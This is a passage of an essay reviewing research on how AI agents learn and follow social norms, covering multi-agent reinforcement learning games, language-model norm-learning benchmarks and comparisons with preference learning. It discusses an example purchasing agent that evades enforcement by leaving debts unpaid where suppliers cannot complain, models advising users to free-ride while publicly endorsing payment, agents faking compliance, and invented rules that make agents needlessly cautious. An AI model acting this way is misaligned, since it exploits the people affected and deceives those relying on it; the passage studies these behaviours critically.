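Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents share 384 berry patches, which can be red, green or blue. A berry is worth 1 point, or 2 to an agent that prefers its colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Any agent can replant a patch in another colour but earns nothing for doing so. A patch regrows faster when more patches share its colour. The group therefore does best when all the patches are one colour, but its members disagree about which, and each would rather eat while others replant.

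The table gives a rough calculation from these rules. The calculation assumes agents eat whatever is ripe and leaves out time spent planting and losses from punishment.

| Patches | Relative regrowth | Average points per berry | Relative group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of colours | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The second game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster when one kind greatly outnumbers the other. Agents that clean up both kinds equally achieve nothing, so they have to agree on which kind to clean and get enough group members to do it.

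The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm without the verdict or the bonuses. They could still hit one another, and had a selfish reason to, because a hit froze a rival for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with classifiers raised the share of the most common colour above 50% on average and earned more than the comparison groups. Over ten runs of the pollution game, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These earnings include losses from being hit but not the bonuses. Total hits were about the same as in the comparison groups in the berry game and higher in the pollution game, so the groups with classifiers did better because they punished different conduct.

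Vinitsky and colleagues describe the process as a bandwagon. Early in training, agents fire more or less at random. If they hit free-riders slightly more often than agents that plant blue, the classifiers learn the difference. Every agent then starts earning bonuses for firing the same way, and the pattern grows. The classifiers' accuracy is high partly because the agents adjust their behaviour to match the predictions.

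The bonus does not depend on whether the group benefits. Some runs settled on blue, which no agent prefers. By the table's figures, a blue group earns a third less than a red or green one, but more than twice as much as a group with no norm and an equal mix of colors.

This kind of result is likely in these games because agreeing on any colour, or on either kind of pollution, helps the group. A norm would be useless if it governed something that didn't affect the harvest, and harmful if enforcing it hurt the group more than agreeing on it helped. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some other game.

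### Visible offences and a frozen classifier

As in the foraging game, the simulation makes offenders easy to spot. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and can turn grey after eating, so one image is enough to identify a likely free-rider. The classifier could not learn a norm against something that leaves no visible trace, such as breaking a promise.

Agents also learned to do pointless work to look compliant. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents in groups that had almost reached a single colour had little left to plant, so they began recolouring berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. The researchers changed the colouring rule to stop this.

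Vinitsky and colleagues then varied the design in the pollution game. When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, groups earned less than with the full public record but more than the comparison groups. Making the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9 points each, reduced earnings slightly.

Letting the classifiers keep learning throughout did far more damage. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training them after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Without that cutoff, earnings rose early and then quickly fell. The researchers could not establish why, but suggested two explanations. Agents that hit cooperative neighbours by accident may train the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved of. Or the classifiers may forget an offence once everyone has given it up, because nobody is punished for it and the record no longer contains examples,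 and the offence then returns.

Hadfield objects to preference learning because the learned standard stays fixed after training while the community's standard changes. A frozen classifier has the same fault, but here it worked better than one that kept updating, which complicates the wider argument.

The problem may lie in this way of training, since an agent can also learn from what people refrain from doing. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has newcomers infer rules from compliance as well as violations. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that a group forbids picking apples on someone else's land, and that without such a rule people would pick them one time in five. After watching 20 people walk past the apples without picking any, the newcomer should put the probability of a rule at 82%, although nobody has been punished.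 The method assumes that members share the same norms. Without that assumption, the newcomer could infer much less about the next person from watching those 20.

### A rule on display

Agents can consult an announced rule even when nobody is breaking it. *Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and others, tests whether this helps by adding an institution to a similar berry game. A three-by-three-square altar in the centre of the map shows the colour that agents are supposed to plant. An agent that steps onto the altar keeps the image in memory, but has to learn from experience what it means.

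An attacker lost 10 points for hitting an agent of the approved colour and gained 10 for hitting any other agent. The target lost 10 either way. Groups with a hidden rule and no altar had the same payoffs, so the two conditions differed only in whether agents could see the rule.

Both kinds of group settled almost entirely on the approved colour, but those with an altar earned more throughout training. Earnings here include berries eaten and penalties received, but not the points agents gained or lost by punishing. The altar groups also punished offenders more and more often, whereas groups with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. Halfway through a game, the hidden-rule groups still had several members free-riding or planting other colours.

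This result is hard to interpret because the approved colour was always red. An agent could do equally well by learning to hit anyone who wasn't red, without looking at the altar. The altar may have made learning easier, but it gave agents no new information about the rule. The paper also doesn't report how many groups the researchers trained, so chance could explain part of the difference.

In their 2024 tutorial, Hadfield and colleagues presented a later version with a changing rule. Seven agents pick apples from six patches in red, blue and green zones, and overpicking can destroy a patch permanently. The altar shows which zone is open. When that zone runs low, the rule changes, and when every zone is depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire, which means nobody should pick. Groups with an altar earned significantly more, depleted fewer apples and punished more accurately than groups under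 the same changing rule without one. The agents also learned to keep visiting the altar.

This is better evidence, because agents can no longer memorize what the altar shows. But zones with more apples are more likely to be opened, so the altar also shows where the apples are, and an agent with no interest in the rule would still have a reason to look. Opening zones at random would separate the benefit of knowing the rule from the benefit of finding apples. The comparison groups also lacked the public record that Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents, so the experiment doesn't show that reading a rule works better than watching everyone's punishments.

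Hadfield and colleagues left open whether agents can learn to "punish what's on the altar" rather than to punish whoever eats blue berries. Only the first lesson would help in a different game. They proposed testing this by training agents in a game with poisonous berries and then moving them to the apple patches.

### Whose announcements count

The altar is the only institution in its environment, and agents are always rewarded for following it. A village, by contrast, may have two chiefs who sound equally official, one whom everyone obeys and one whom everyone ignores. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language-model agent could tell which of two such authorities the group obeys.

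Their agent, which runs on GPT-4, joins a farming community called Skymeadow with the instruction to "be a good citizen". At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The other villagers pick fruit according to fixed scripts and criticize anyone who chooses differently.

The normative module is a set of extra steps between the agent's plans and its actions. For each action the agent considers, the module prompts the language model to judge whether the community would criticize it and whether each chieftain would. Each chieftain has a weight, which falls when the answer for that chieftain differs from the answer for the community. If each mismatch halved the weight, four mismatches would reduce it to a sixteenth of its original value. The agent then chooses an action that it expects won't be criticized.

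In one experiment, the only chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers picked another fruit and criticized anyone who obeyed her. The agent with the module still picked apples some of the time when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five. An agent without the module kept picking a large proportion of apples despite the criticism. In another experiment, all the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it.

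Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. The task was made easier because the villagers agreed with one another and their criticism could name the chieftain whom the offender had disobeyed. The researchers also didn't measure whether the community gained from cooperating. They told the agents that everyone would be better off harvesting the same crop.

The agents' conversations also sometimes did not match what was happening. In a sample transcript, an agent called Alice scolds the others round after round for rushing to pick apples, although nearly everyone, including Alice, is picking bananas. GPT-4 is long out of date, but in 2026 Wynn and colleagues found that even frontier models consistently failed to learn unfamiliar norms when they had only a memory of past events to help them.

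A deeper problem is that an agent could have succeeded in both experiments by copying its neighbours and ignoring the chieftains. Identifying the right chieftain becomes useful only when the rule changes. Suppose the villagers pick apples and two chieftains recommend apples. The villagers might be obeying either one, or both chieftains might just be describing what people already do. If one chieftain switches to plums and the villagers start picking plums and criticizing apple-pickers, the newcomer learns who has authority. Authority here means influence over what people sanction, and there is little evidence of it when nothing changes.

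An institution's authority can also be limited to certain matters. The 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of religious groups in the United States, which may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. An agent that gave each institution a single weight would learn roughly how often people follow it, but not which matters it has authority over.

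### How much the designers supplied

The three studies leave different things for the agents to learn.

| | Vinitsky and colleagues | *Altared Environments* | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the norm's content | Chance events early in training | The researchers | The researchers |
| Evidence available to the agent | Everyone's punishments | An announcement and its own gains and losses | Announcements, criticism and neighbours' choices |
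| Who enforces the norm | Learning agents | Learning agents | Mostly scripted villagers |
| Reason to punish | A built-in bonus for agreeing with the group | A payment from the game | Scripts, or the language model's own responses |

None of these studies explains why anyone would bother to punish, which is the question Hadfield and Weingast's theory most needs to answer. The bonus in Vinitsky and colleagues' design acts like an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers, and in the pollution game it was worth as much as an apple. They never tested agents that could see the classifier's verdict but received no bonus, so nobody knows whether agents that merely recognized the norm would have enforced it. In *Altared Environments*, one correct punishment earns as much as five of an agent's favourite berries. Sarkar and colleagues list the incentive to sanction among the questions they did not study.

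The simulations are not evidence that self-interested agents would create such an order by themselves. That may not matter to an engineer, who can give an agent whatever motives are useful.

Anagnou and Salge (2026) similarly complain in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that researchers who build norm-following machinery into language-model agents end up studying "the norms we put in". Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a real norm: members of the group must come to behave alike, the pattern must depend on how they treat one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different patterns.

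Vinitsky and colleagues' groups do best on these tests, because different runs ended with different colours and the groups punished agents that departed from their group's colour. A full test would also disable the beams to see whether planting changed. The first altar experiment fails the third test because the payoffs always favoured red. Skymeadow fails the second because the scripted villagers would keep picking the same fruit if all criticism stopped.

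Agents can learn to punish without a bonus for doing so when punishing protects their own income. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms competed in a simulated market and learned only from their profits. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any rival that undercut them by starting a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. The algorithms that punished were the ones that had been undercut, so this was not third-party enforcement. The customers who paid the higher prices had no part in setting the norm.

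## Normative competence and how language models perform on it

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that provoked them, and adjust later behaviour. In a November 2026 test with made-up rules, the best language model finished its task and obeyed the rule in about 55% of trials. Models learned mostly from their own violations.

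### Knowledge, instructions and competence

Language models have learned many norms. GPT-4.5, for example, predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour. But this knowledge comes from text written before the model's training ended, so it doesn't cover a rule that one office adopted last month. Normative competence also differs from following instructions. If a user asks for a tick at the end of every message, a model can add one. A normatively competent model would detect that colleagues ignore messages without a tick and start adding one without being asked.

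Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also give a formal definition. An agent enters an environment θ = (*C*, *σ*, *π*) without knowing which of many possible environments it is in.

- *C* is the classification scheme, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or impermissible.
- *σ* is the sanctioning scheme, which gives the probability of each response that a member might make to a violation.
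- *π* is the joint policy, meaning what all the members actually do. It has to be an equilibrium.

The agent starts with some idea of how likely each environment is and revises it after every reaction it observes. Its reward combines material gains with the sanctions it suffers. The agent is *ε*-competent across a range of environments if

average of [*V*_informed(θ) − *V*_agent(θ)] ≤ *ε*,

where *V*_agent is the total reward the agent can expect in environment θ, and *V*_informed is what an agent that knew θ from the start could expect.

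Suppose a courier robot works in many towns. Half of them want parcels left at the front door, and the other half want them at the back. The robot earns $100 on its first day but loses $20 if it uses the wrong door, after which it knows the rule. If it can learn only from complaints, it will guess wrong in half the towns and average $90, so *ε* cannot be less than 10. A robot that first watches another courier can bring *ε* close to zero. Memorizing one town's rules helps little, because the average covers all the towns.

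### Competence without compliance

An agent can meet this standard and still break rules. In one of the essay's examples, a purchasing agent works for a retailer whose supplier has won a court judgment over unpaid bills but can't afford to lose the retailer as a customer. Suppose 100 suppliers hold such judgments, and other retailers in the area pay 95 of every 100. The agent works out that 40 of the suppliers depend on the retailer too heavily to complain, and pays only the other 60. It suffers no sanction and keeps the money, so it is highly competent by this standard.

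The agent lacks normative compliance, since it breaks the rule wherever it can get away with it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell measure compliance by sanction regret, the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond what it would commit under the group's equilibrium, with later acts usually counting for less. Without that discount, the purchasing agent's sanction regret is 40 − 5 = 35, even though nobody caught it. An agent that left only five judgments unpaid would have zero regret, because the standard is what members of the group actually do, not perfect obedience.

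Under these two definitions, no member of a group in equilibrium can gain by deviating, so the purchasing agent should not have been able to profit from leaving bills unpaid. It can profit only if it has abilities that the existing members lacked, such as working out with little effort which of 100 suppliers will stay silent. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell seem to have this in mind when they warn that AI systems may get around existing enforcement in unexpected ways. Very capable agents are therefore the most likely to be competent without complying.

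The measure is also crude because it counts every violation equally. An agent that ignored a dress code 35 times would have the same regret as the one that left 35 extra debts unpaid.

### The impartial spectator

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell base their model of a competent and compliant agent on the work of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist. Smith thought that a moral person imagines a fair-minded, well-informed observer and considers how this impartial spectator would judge an action by the community's standards. Such a person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody will ever blame them. An agent needs competence to predict the spectator's verdict and compliance to act on it in private.

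Sanction regret captures only part of this, because it counts only what the community classifies as wrong. An agent that takes part in a cruelty the community permits has no sanction regret, but Smith's moral person might still feel blameworthy for it.

The essay lists five abilities that a competent agent would need. Applied to the purchasing agent, they are roughly as follows.

- **Feedback detection and attribution:** noticing that a supplier has become slow to reply and connecting this with a late payment.
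- **Counterfactual norm reasoning:** predicting, before raising prices in a shortage, how customers and regulators would react.
- **Normative meta-learning:** learning what sanctions have in common across communities, so that each new one takes less time to understand.
- **Normative information seeking:** knowing which institution can settle an unclear case, and asking it.
- **Principal-agent alignment:** telling the retailer what a decision could cost in sanctions, and distinguishing a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake.

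The 2026 tests mostly concern feedback detection and attribution. Sarkar and colleagues' farming experiment came closer to testing information seeking, since an agent had to work out which chieftain the villagers obeyed.

### A newcomer who gets no response

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules that were unlikely to appear as norms in a model's training data. They adapted 38 from the kind of instructions developers use to test models, such as including a tick or writing fewer than 30 words. The other ten use invented words, such as "plok" for "therefore". Models can usually follow such instructions when a user states them, so the experiment mainly tests whether an agent can find the rule.

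The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with about 4 billion parameters. It joined two established members, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, to debate 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level multiple-choice problems.

1. Each agent writes an initial answer with its reasoning.
2. In three further rounds, the established members read each other's answers and revise their own, always following the rule.
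3. In some rounds the newcomer only watches. In the others it takes part, and if its last message satisfied the rule, the members share their reasoning with it. If not, they reply "No response."
4. The newcomer always watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

The newcomer is a weak problem-solver and answers more questions correctly when it can read the members' reasoning, so it has a good reason to learn the rule.

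With only a memory of its last ten debates, it almost never did. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, much lower than when the members shared their reasoning unconditionally. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also largely failed a version of this test.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate model that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs.

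- Direct Edit gives the model past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit asks the model to state the rule in a sentence or two and then apply it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the members accepted with messages that they ignored.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the rule to be and what each member seems to believe.

All of this helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, and its messages followed the rule about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, because an error in stating the rule spoils every later message. Averaged over the designs, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time and the other two about 35%.

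Results also varied with the type of rule. The categories in the table overlap.

| Type of rule | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a tick | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a fixed place | End with "klomble" | About 45% |
| Use a word a minimum number of times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
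| Replace a word throughout | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of these differences probably arise because a rule is hard to carry out, not because it is hard to discover. Counting words is hard for small models even when they have learned what to count. Other differences look arbitrary. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B learned to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time but "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

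Differences in the prompts make the comparison with the memory-only newcomer less clear. That newcomer had instructions to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if others would not engage, but its prompt never mentioned a rule. The prompts for three of the modules included the information that members followed a hidden rule, and the Theory of Mind prompt also included advice to look for small symbols and punctuation. So part of the improvement may come from being told that a rule existed. If so, the models' main weakness was failing to consider that there might be one, which would also fit the behavior of the AI Village agents that kept sending thank-you emails to people who never replied.

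### Copying the wrong things

In a further experiment, individual members had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star or the word "side". The newcomers copied these habits too, and the combinations of module and model that best followed the real rule copied them the most. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule but also inferred that every message needed a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish".

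This is weaker evidence of a failure to understand norms than Wynn and colleagues suggest. The Direct Edit prompt asks the model to match the communication patterns in past conversations, and copying a member's habits does that. Copying is also a sensible precaution when an extra star takes no effort and a mistake means exclusion. The results for the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are stronger evidence, because their prompts asked for the rule itself. The past conversations contained the information needed to separate rules from habits, since a feature that appears in one member's accepted messages and not in the other's cannot be compulsory. These modules copied less than the others, but still a great deal.

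The researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying these habits would leave less room for the answer and the rule. A sonnet takes up roughly 110 words, leaving about 90. The newcomer and its module both knew about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following still fell steeply in nearly every condition, which suggests that the newcomer kept copying habits a selective learner would have dropped. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models used for the module, both fell by more than half.

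Wynn and colleagues contrast this with how children learn. Young children often copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms. But in a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer of them when copying had a downside. The contrast is suggestive, though children watching an adult handle objects have cues that a text-only model lacks, such as the adult's face and tone of voice. Wynn and colleagues also inferred continued copying partly from the fall in performance, but long-winded habits make the real rule harder to spot too, which could explain some of the fall.

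The experiment has other limits. The newcomer gets the same message, "No response.", whichever rule it breaks, so it can tell that something was wrong but not what. People often respond with silence too, but the person who broke the rule usually has other evidence. The newcomer was a small model in the main experiments, and the strongest module model had 31 billion parameters. The experiments included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about small models than about language models in general.

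### Stronger models in a café

*NormGym*, by Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, puts much stronger models in the newcomer's place. The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café, where six to ten agents order, sit down and leave. One of 50 arbitrary rules applies, and at least one other agent breaks it. A red X, visible to everyone, marks any offender for one step. Completing a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both of the newcomer's goals.

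The newcomer has 200 steps in which to learn the rule, and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then faces new situations in which the shortest route always breaks the rule. It succeeds only if it completes both goals without breaking the rule.

| Type of rule | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rule | Best human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody leaves by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
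| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | Each social group has its own door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All rules | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when it knew the rule than when it had to find it, so most of its failures came from not finding the rule. This is good evidence that competence and instruction-following are separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24% of trials, and none of the four small open-weight models reached 4%. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places, such as a library or a bank, with a success rate of 51.3%.

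The human figures do not show that people are better at these tasks. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, an average of four attempts per rule, and Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The researchers wanted to show that the tasks were solvable and made no claim about people's average ability.

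The models' stated beliefs improved most after the models broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares from anyone in another social group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but it revised this belief only when it was penalized itself. Human participants more often reported learning from watching others.

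The design may explain part of this. The prompt pointed out the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while a red X in an image marked everyone else's. The models also kept a full record of only the last ten steps. But at about three counterexamples per step, some 30 of those 173 moves would have been in the record at any time, so the short record alone can't account for the error. An agent that learns mainly by offending people is also a problem in practice because, like the courier robot that learns only from complaints, it can never get *ε* close to zero.

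Copying was less of a problem here than in *Reading the Room*. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model stayed perfect on six, though these were all rules it had already mastered. The written guesses were less impressive. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real one. An invented restriction does no harm if the agent can still reach its goals, but in an ordinary workplace it could make an agent needlessly cautious.

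Training has not yet helped much. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a rule. On rules it hadn't seen in training, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 trials). It still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Because the model is very small, the result is weak evidence of what training could do for a large one.

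### Group chats

Results are more encouraging for norms that people might really have. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed models in simulated group chats with three or four other members, played by another language model. Each chat had an unstated norm. In one, friends responded to bad exam results with dark jokes, so a sympathetic message violated the norm. The other members sanctioned violations by objecting, mocking or changing the subject.

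Within three turns of a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, retracted or changed its tone 84.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7% of the time. Four open-weight models did so between 57.6% and 71.9% of the time. The two leading models also learned from watching. The more examples of the norm they had seen before their first violation, the fewer violations they committed afterwards, with modest correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The other four models showed no such pattern.

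Apologizing is easier than working out a rule, which may explain much of the difference from *NormGym*. The norms in *SCENE* are also familiar from human conversation, so a model that detects disapproval can make a good guess at the reason. The sanctions were also more informative than a red X or "No response." Models repaired 80.4% of violations after someone openly objected, but only 61.4% after mockery. The lower rate after mockery matters because small societies such as the Ju/'hoansi rely heavily on it.

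Models also had difficulty with norms that conflicted with their default style. They complied 99.3% of the time in chats where people used informal address, but only 64.3% of the time where the norm was formal. They also tended to write full answers where the group preferred short ones. In these cases the models probably followed the helpful-assistant style they had learned in training, and the local evidence was too weak to change it. A Gemini model both played the other members and scored the conversations, which may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro.

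Anagnou and Salge object that many experiments write the agent's reason to care into the prompt, which hides whatever reasons it already has. This objection applies to *NormGym*, whose prompt includes the number of points the model will lose. *SCENE* gives the model no goal, but the model usually tries to make amends anyway. Training on human conversation, or on people's ratings of answers, has apparently made disapproval matter to these models in some practical sense.

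### Using a norm against the group

Knowing what a group approves of can also help an agent exploit the group. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three open-weight models to advise a user in a two-player game. Each player decides whether to help pay $1.50 for something worth $3 to each of them. If both pay, they split the bill and gain $2.25 each. If only one pays, that player gains $1.50 and the other gains $3. If neither pays, both get nothing. The prompt also included the percentage of the wider community who thought it was good to pay.

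As that percentage rose, the models tended to recommend paying less often. They apparently treated the community's opinion as a sign that the other player would pay, in which case the user could save the money. A selfish player does better by not paying once the chance that the other will pay exceeds two-thirds, and in the simplest version of the prompt the models stopped recommending payment at about that level. When the prompt also included the user's desire to conform and be consistent, the models instead recommended paying more often as community support rose.

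In another version the bill was $4.50, so a selfish player did better by not paying, whatever the other player did. The models also had to recommend an opinion for the user to express in public. The more the community favoured paying, the more often the models advised the user to say that people should pay, but they almost never advised the user to actually pay.

This partly resembles the case of the purchasing agent, which used its knowledge of the suppliers to decide which debts to leave unpaid. Unlike that case, the game involved no sanctions, and the prompt in the first version didn't say how the community's opinion should count. By Hadfield's definition, a majority opinion that nobody enforces isn't a norm. The experiment does show that the same information can make a model more cooperative or more exploitative, depending on a few sentences about what the user wants.

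### Groups made up of models

A normative order needs members who sustain norms as well as newcomers who learn them. Groups of language models can agree on conventions. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs, each picks a name for something, and both gain if the names match. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every language model that reached agreement did so faster than the standard mathematical model of the game, which takes about 2,076 interactions. The fastest language model was 28 times as fast.

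*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an earlier experiment against the objection that agreement of this kind may only reflect copies of the same model favouring the same words. It points out that groups came to favour some conventions over others even when individual agents started with no preference, and that small committed minorities could overturn an established convention. People usually switch to a new convention when 21–25% of the group insists on it. The 2026 benchmark could estimate this share for seven of twelve models, and none of those estimates fell in the human range.

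Matching names serves everyone's interests, so nobody has to enforce it. The public goods game is a harder test. Players choose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of four agents play for 20 rounds with the fund multiplied by 1.6, so each point contributed returned 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. They also asked each agent privately what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, because agents may contribute equally without agreeing on what they ought to do.

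The agents came to agree on both questions, but less closely on what was acceptable. Just asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10, depending on the model, which makes it hard to measure an agent's expectations without changing its behaviour. Agents that contributed too little received worse ratings from the others and had less chance of choosing their next group, but this had little effect on what they gave, while discussion had a much larger effect. The models were small and dated, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but the result fits the evidence from *SCENE* that language models respond best when somebody tells them what they did wrong.

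Language models are less reliable when they sanction others themselves. *Outraged AI* (2025) adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party game for language models, with 60 rounds in which an observer could spend up to 9 points to cut a selfish player's earnings to zero. It concludes that the models put emotion before cost when enforcing fairness, so they do at least react to unfairness. But when every player in a public goods game could punish every other, the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) punished generous contributors more than selfish ones. Revenge does not explain this, because the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next round. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference.

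The contrast may arise because a single selfish player dividing money is a familiar situation with an obvious culprit, whereas a list of contributions is not. More deliberate reasoning may not solve the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without, and found that models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride. Misdirected sanctions can also encourage the wrong behavior. If the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model boycotted the seller for delivering on time, the seller would have a reason to deliver late.

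## Comparison with learning preferences, principles and laws

Language models are still poor at learning unfamiliar norms, so developers may prefer an approach to alignment that doesn't depend on that skill. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the main alternatives "meritorious and worth pursuing". But they predict that any effort to elicit people's values, preferences, laws or norms and encode them in AI systems will almost surely fail. The alternatives differ in what they aim at, where their data come from, when the system judges an action, and how they handle disagreement and change.

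### A booking in a shared laboratory

This section uses one invented example throughout. At ten in the morning, a chemist on a two-week visit to a laboratory tells an AI agent to book the shared mass spectrometer for tomorrow. The online calendar shows one free slot and accepts bookings from anyone. By custom, however, visitors wait until five in the afternoon to book, after the resident staff have taken the slots they need. The custom is unwritten, and the chemist hasn't heard of it. Resident staff are curt with visitors who book earlier, and slow to help them with their next sample. The agent can read the calendar's history and the laboratory's group chat.

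A normatively competent agent would check these records and predict the residents' reaction. If it was also normatively compliant, it would wait until five even if nobody was likely to notice, and tell the chemist why. If the work was urgent, it could ask a resident for an exception.

### Ratings, demonstrations and questions

An agent trained on human ratings would probably book the slot at once. The people who rated its answers have never seen this laboratory. They presumably favoured agents that did what users asked and checked before doing anything risky, and booking a free slot doesn't look risky. Direct preference optimization, which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model, would probably give the same result. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that both methods treat raters' choices as the primary source of information about what is right.

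*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is misleading to describe ratings as preferences. Raters seldom report what they would want for themselves, and instead answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. The paper calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and concludes that the ratings are only data from which a model learns a standard of conduct. This fits the way developers instruct raters, and it makes the contrast between learning preferences and learning norms partly a difference in wording. But the standard a model learns from ratings is general and stays fixed until the developer retrains the model, so an agent could meet it perfectly and still jump the queue.

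An agent using inverse reinforcement learning would start from the calendar's history, find that visitors nearly always book after five, and look for a reward function that explains this. The simplest explanation is that visitors like booking late. An agent that inferred this would correctly wait until five, but for the wrong reason, so it would keep waiting even after the laboratory had dropped the custom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a deeper problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified in 2018. An algorithm cannot determine from behaviour alone whether people pursue what they want or systematically act against it, even if it favours simple explanations.

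Hadfield-Menell helped develop a more cautious version, the assistance game, in 2016. A person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has a reason to watch and ask. Suppose the slot is worth 10 points to the chemist, a booking the chemist would regret loses 40 points, and a question loses 1 point for the interruption. If *q* is the probability of regret, booking at once yields an average of 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* points, and asking first yields 10(1 − *q*) − 1. The agent should therefore ask whenever *q* is above 2.5%.

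This is a strong point in favour of preference learning, because a very small doubt is enough to make the agent careful. But the agent will have that doubt only if it has considered that a booking might offend somebody. And if it asked the chemist, who doesn't know about the custom either, the chemist would tell it to go ahead. The AI Village agents would have had the same difficulty if they had asked Adam Binksmith about their thank-you emails, since by his own account his team hadn't thought the matter through.

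### Written principles and plural values

A constitution, which OpenAI calls a model specification, might tell the agent to follow instructions and to be considerate to third parties. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such principles have no structure that fixes what they mean in a new case. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers. In the laboratory, being considerate could mean leaving the slot for a resident or keeping an expensive instrument in use.

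In her 2025 talk, Hadfield argued that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to interpret it. Constitutions use general phrases such as "due process" so that they will survive change. Interpreting those phrases requires procedures that determine who may argue, what counts as evidence and how nine judges resolve a disagreement. An AI developer's document usually comes with nothing comparable.

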